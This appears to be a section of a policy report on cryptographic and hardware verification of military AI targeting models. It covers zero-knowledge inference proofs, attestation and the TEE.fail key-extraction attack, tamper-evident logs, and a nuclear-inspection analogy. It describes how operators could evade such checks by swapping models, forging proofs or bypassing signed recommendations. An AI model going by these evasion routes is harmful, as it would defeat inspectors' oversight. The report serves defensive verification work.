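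### Language models with billions of parameters

Until recently, proofs for the language models that targeting platforms now include were far too slow. In November 2025, *DiFR* called the computation they required prohibitive. It cited zkLLM, a 2024 system that needed 986 seconds to make a cryptographic commitment to a model with 13 billion parameters and another 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. A newer system took about 2,646 seconds for each token (a word or part of a word) from a model with 7 billion parameters. In *zkGPT*, also presented in 2025, Qu, Sun and colleagues produced a proof for the much smaller GPT-2 in about 22 seconds.

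A year later the largest proved model was about 30 times bigger. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on a single H100 graphics processor. The operator needs 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that commitment covers about 16 million requests. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), citing Anthropic's paper, reports that an earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

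*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the computations of models with about 32 billion parameters and handles longer texts than FlashProve, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little of the model, and about 19,000 would reveal all of it. An army that attached a proof to each of 400 targets a day would reveal its whole model in about seven weeks.

| | Parameters | Proving time | Checking time | Hides the weights |
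|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one pass | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 17 seconds | Yes |

The systems ran on different hardware, and FlashProve's time is an average over many requests. Its time is also lower because each token uses only about 17 billion of the model's parameters. The zkLLM times come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which proposes a much faster method. With this method, the operator commits to every intermediate value in a few milliseconds and then reveals a few of them for checking. But the operator must also reveal some of the model's weights, which an army might refuse to do.

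FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, perhaps 750 words, much less than a typical intelligence file. It also doesn't hide the model's architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time it takes to produce a proof could leak information about the weights, according to Infobae. By default, a proof covers only one token of the reply, though an optional setting checks every token against a looser standard.

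A bigger problem for verification is that both systems' proofs cover a whole-number version of the model, which often behaves differently from the ordinary one. Solberg found that the two versions of his main test model agreed on the next token 86.3 per cent of the time. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary software matched FlashProve's version at every token. An army would therefore have to use the whole-number version in the field, or its proofs would be about a system it does not use. Speed need not be an obstacle, since Solberg's version generated text about as fast as a common compressed version when handling one request at a time, and at 79 per cent of that speed with 32 at once.

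In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid the problem by generating proofs for models as companies run them. His main timing, 450 seconds, is for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and part of the argument that the faster method leaks no secrets is unfinished. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) scales to a model with 70 billion parameters by proving only a random sample of its layers, but reports just one run at that size.

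Anyone who relies on these proofs must also trust the software that checks them. FlashProve has a slow checker with mathematically verified properties and a fast one without them. The two agreed on every test proof, but Anthropic does not guarantee that its paper, formal proofs and code describe exactly the same system. Some other proof systems depend on secret numbers from their initial setup. Anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs, so an army should not be allowed to run the setup alone.

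### Secure hardware

A proof about a committed model does not show that the army uses that model. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap and compare it to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars' software behaved differently during emissions tests.

Secure hardware can provide some assurance about a model that stays secret. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the processor. When a program starts, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with the key, a step called attestation. An inspector then checks whether the signed hash matches the hash of the audited model. The processor can also run the inspector's tests on the secret model and release only the results. In older studies that Scaramuzza and colleagues cite, programs on secure hardware took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as usual, far less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof adds. AI companies are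 also developing this approach for their own models, as in Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*.

The inspector has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the attestation key. That assumption is hard to justify when the operator under inspection owns the building and the computers. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted attestation keys from Intel processors using equipment costing less than $1,000 attached to a server's memory. Rival states would also disagree about which manufacturers to trust. Iran, for example, is unlikely to accept a signature from an American chip as evidence about an American targeting system.

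Attestation also covers only the computers that produce it, so the army could run another model on a different machine. It could make this harder by programming its targeting database to reject any software recommendation without a valid signature. But officers would still need to be able to enter targets by hand, and they could copy those targets from an unapproved system.

### Tamper-evident logs

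A tamper-evident log protects the records that an investigator would need after a bad strike. Each entry contains a hash of the entry before it. Changing an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the copy in the next entry. The operator could hide the change by rewriting every later entry, so each evening it sends the latest hash to someone outside the command, such as an inspector general or a court. The hash reveals nothing about the targets if the entries include secret random numbers.

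If Central Command had done this on 28 February, investigators could now check whether anyone had since edited its records of the Minab strike. They would have to trust the person holding the hash, but not Central Command after that evening. A log does not protect against entries that were false when staff wrote them. Staff can also leave out a strike, though an inspector might notice by comparing the log with the number of weapons used.

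Logs and proofs are more useful together. The operator logs every input and output, and the inspector later picks entries at random and asks for proofs that the committed model produced them. If another model produced 1 per cent of the entries and gave different outputs, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those entries. With a points table, the proofs for that sample would take about three minutes.

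### The precedent of nuclear warheads

Rival states have spent decades on a similar problem with nuclear weapons. A state that agrees to dismantle warheads has to show inspectors that the objects are real warheads without revealing their secret design. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on equipment that would measure an object behind an information barrier and display only whether it passed. They never put it into routine use. One difficulty is that each side fears the other has tampered with the equipment to fake a pass or record secrets.

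In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge test that does not need such a barrier. It compares an object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Neutrons pass through the object and leave a pattern of counts in a set of detectors. The owner has already secretly loaded the detectors with the opposite of a genuine warhead's pattern, so a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total. The inspector then sees a uniform result and learns nothing about the design, while a fake produces visible differences.

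The owner could cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the owner must prepare two sets, and the inspector chooses at random which set to use on the accepted warhead and which on the object being tested. A set loaded for a fake gives the wrong result on the accepted warhead, so a cheating owner has a 50% chance of being caught in each round. After 20 rounds, the chance of never being caught is about one in a million. In 2016 a Princeton team showed that the method could distinguish different arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, but it has not been tried on warheads in a treaty inspection.

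The inspector also needs a genuine warhead for comparison. The proposal is to take one at random from a missile ready for use, because a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. An inspector of targeting software could similarly pick recommendations at random from a list officers already use, instead of testing a copy the army has prepared.

The comparison with warheads fails because software is easy to copy and change. A warhead contains scarce nuclear material, and inspectors can count it, seal it and recognise it later. Dismantling it leaves the owner with one fewer. An army that deletes a model in front of inspectors may still have copies elsewhere, and it can change the threshold of a model within hours of an inspection. Inspectors can confirm that a particular file matches a commitment, but they cannot confirm that there are no other files.

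### Inputs, labels and law

Even a perfect cryptographic proof would not have protected the school in Minab. If a committed model had used the outdated record, the operator could have truthfully proved that the model processed it correctly. The cryptography would also have helped an investigator confirm what the record contained at the time of the strike, but not whether it matched the building.

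The same limit applies to proofs of test scores, because a valid proof of 100 per cent accuracy shows only that the model agreed with the test labels. A proof that the army trained its model on an approved set of files would show which files it used, but not whether the analysts who wrote them were right.

An operator can prove that a system met some legal requirements, such as never selecting anything on the no-strike list. Other requirements, such as weighing civilian harm against military advantage, depend on judgment, and there is no agreed formula for a proof to check. An army could write its own formula and prove that the system always followed it, but someone would still have to decide whether the formula was lawful, and would probably need to see it to do so.
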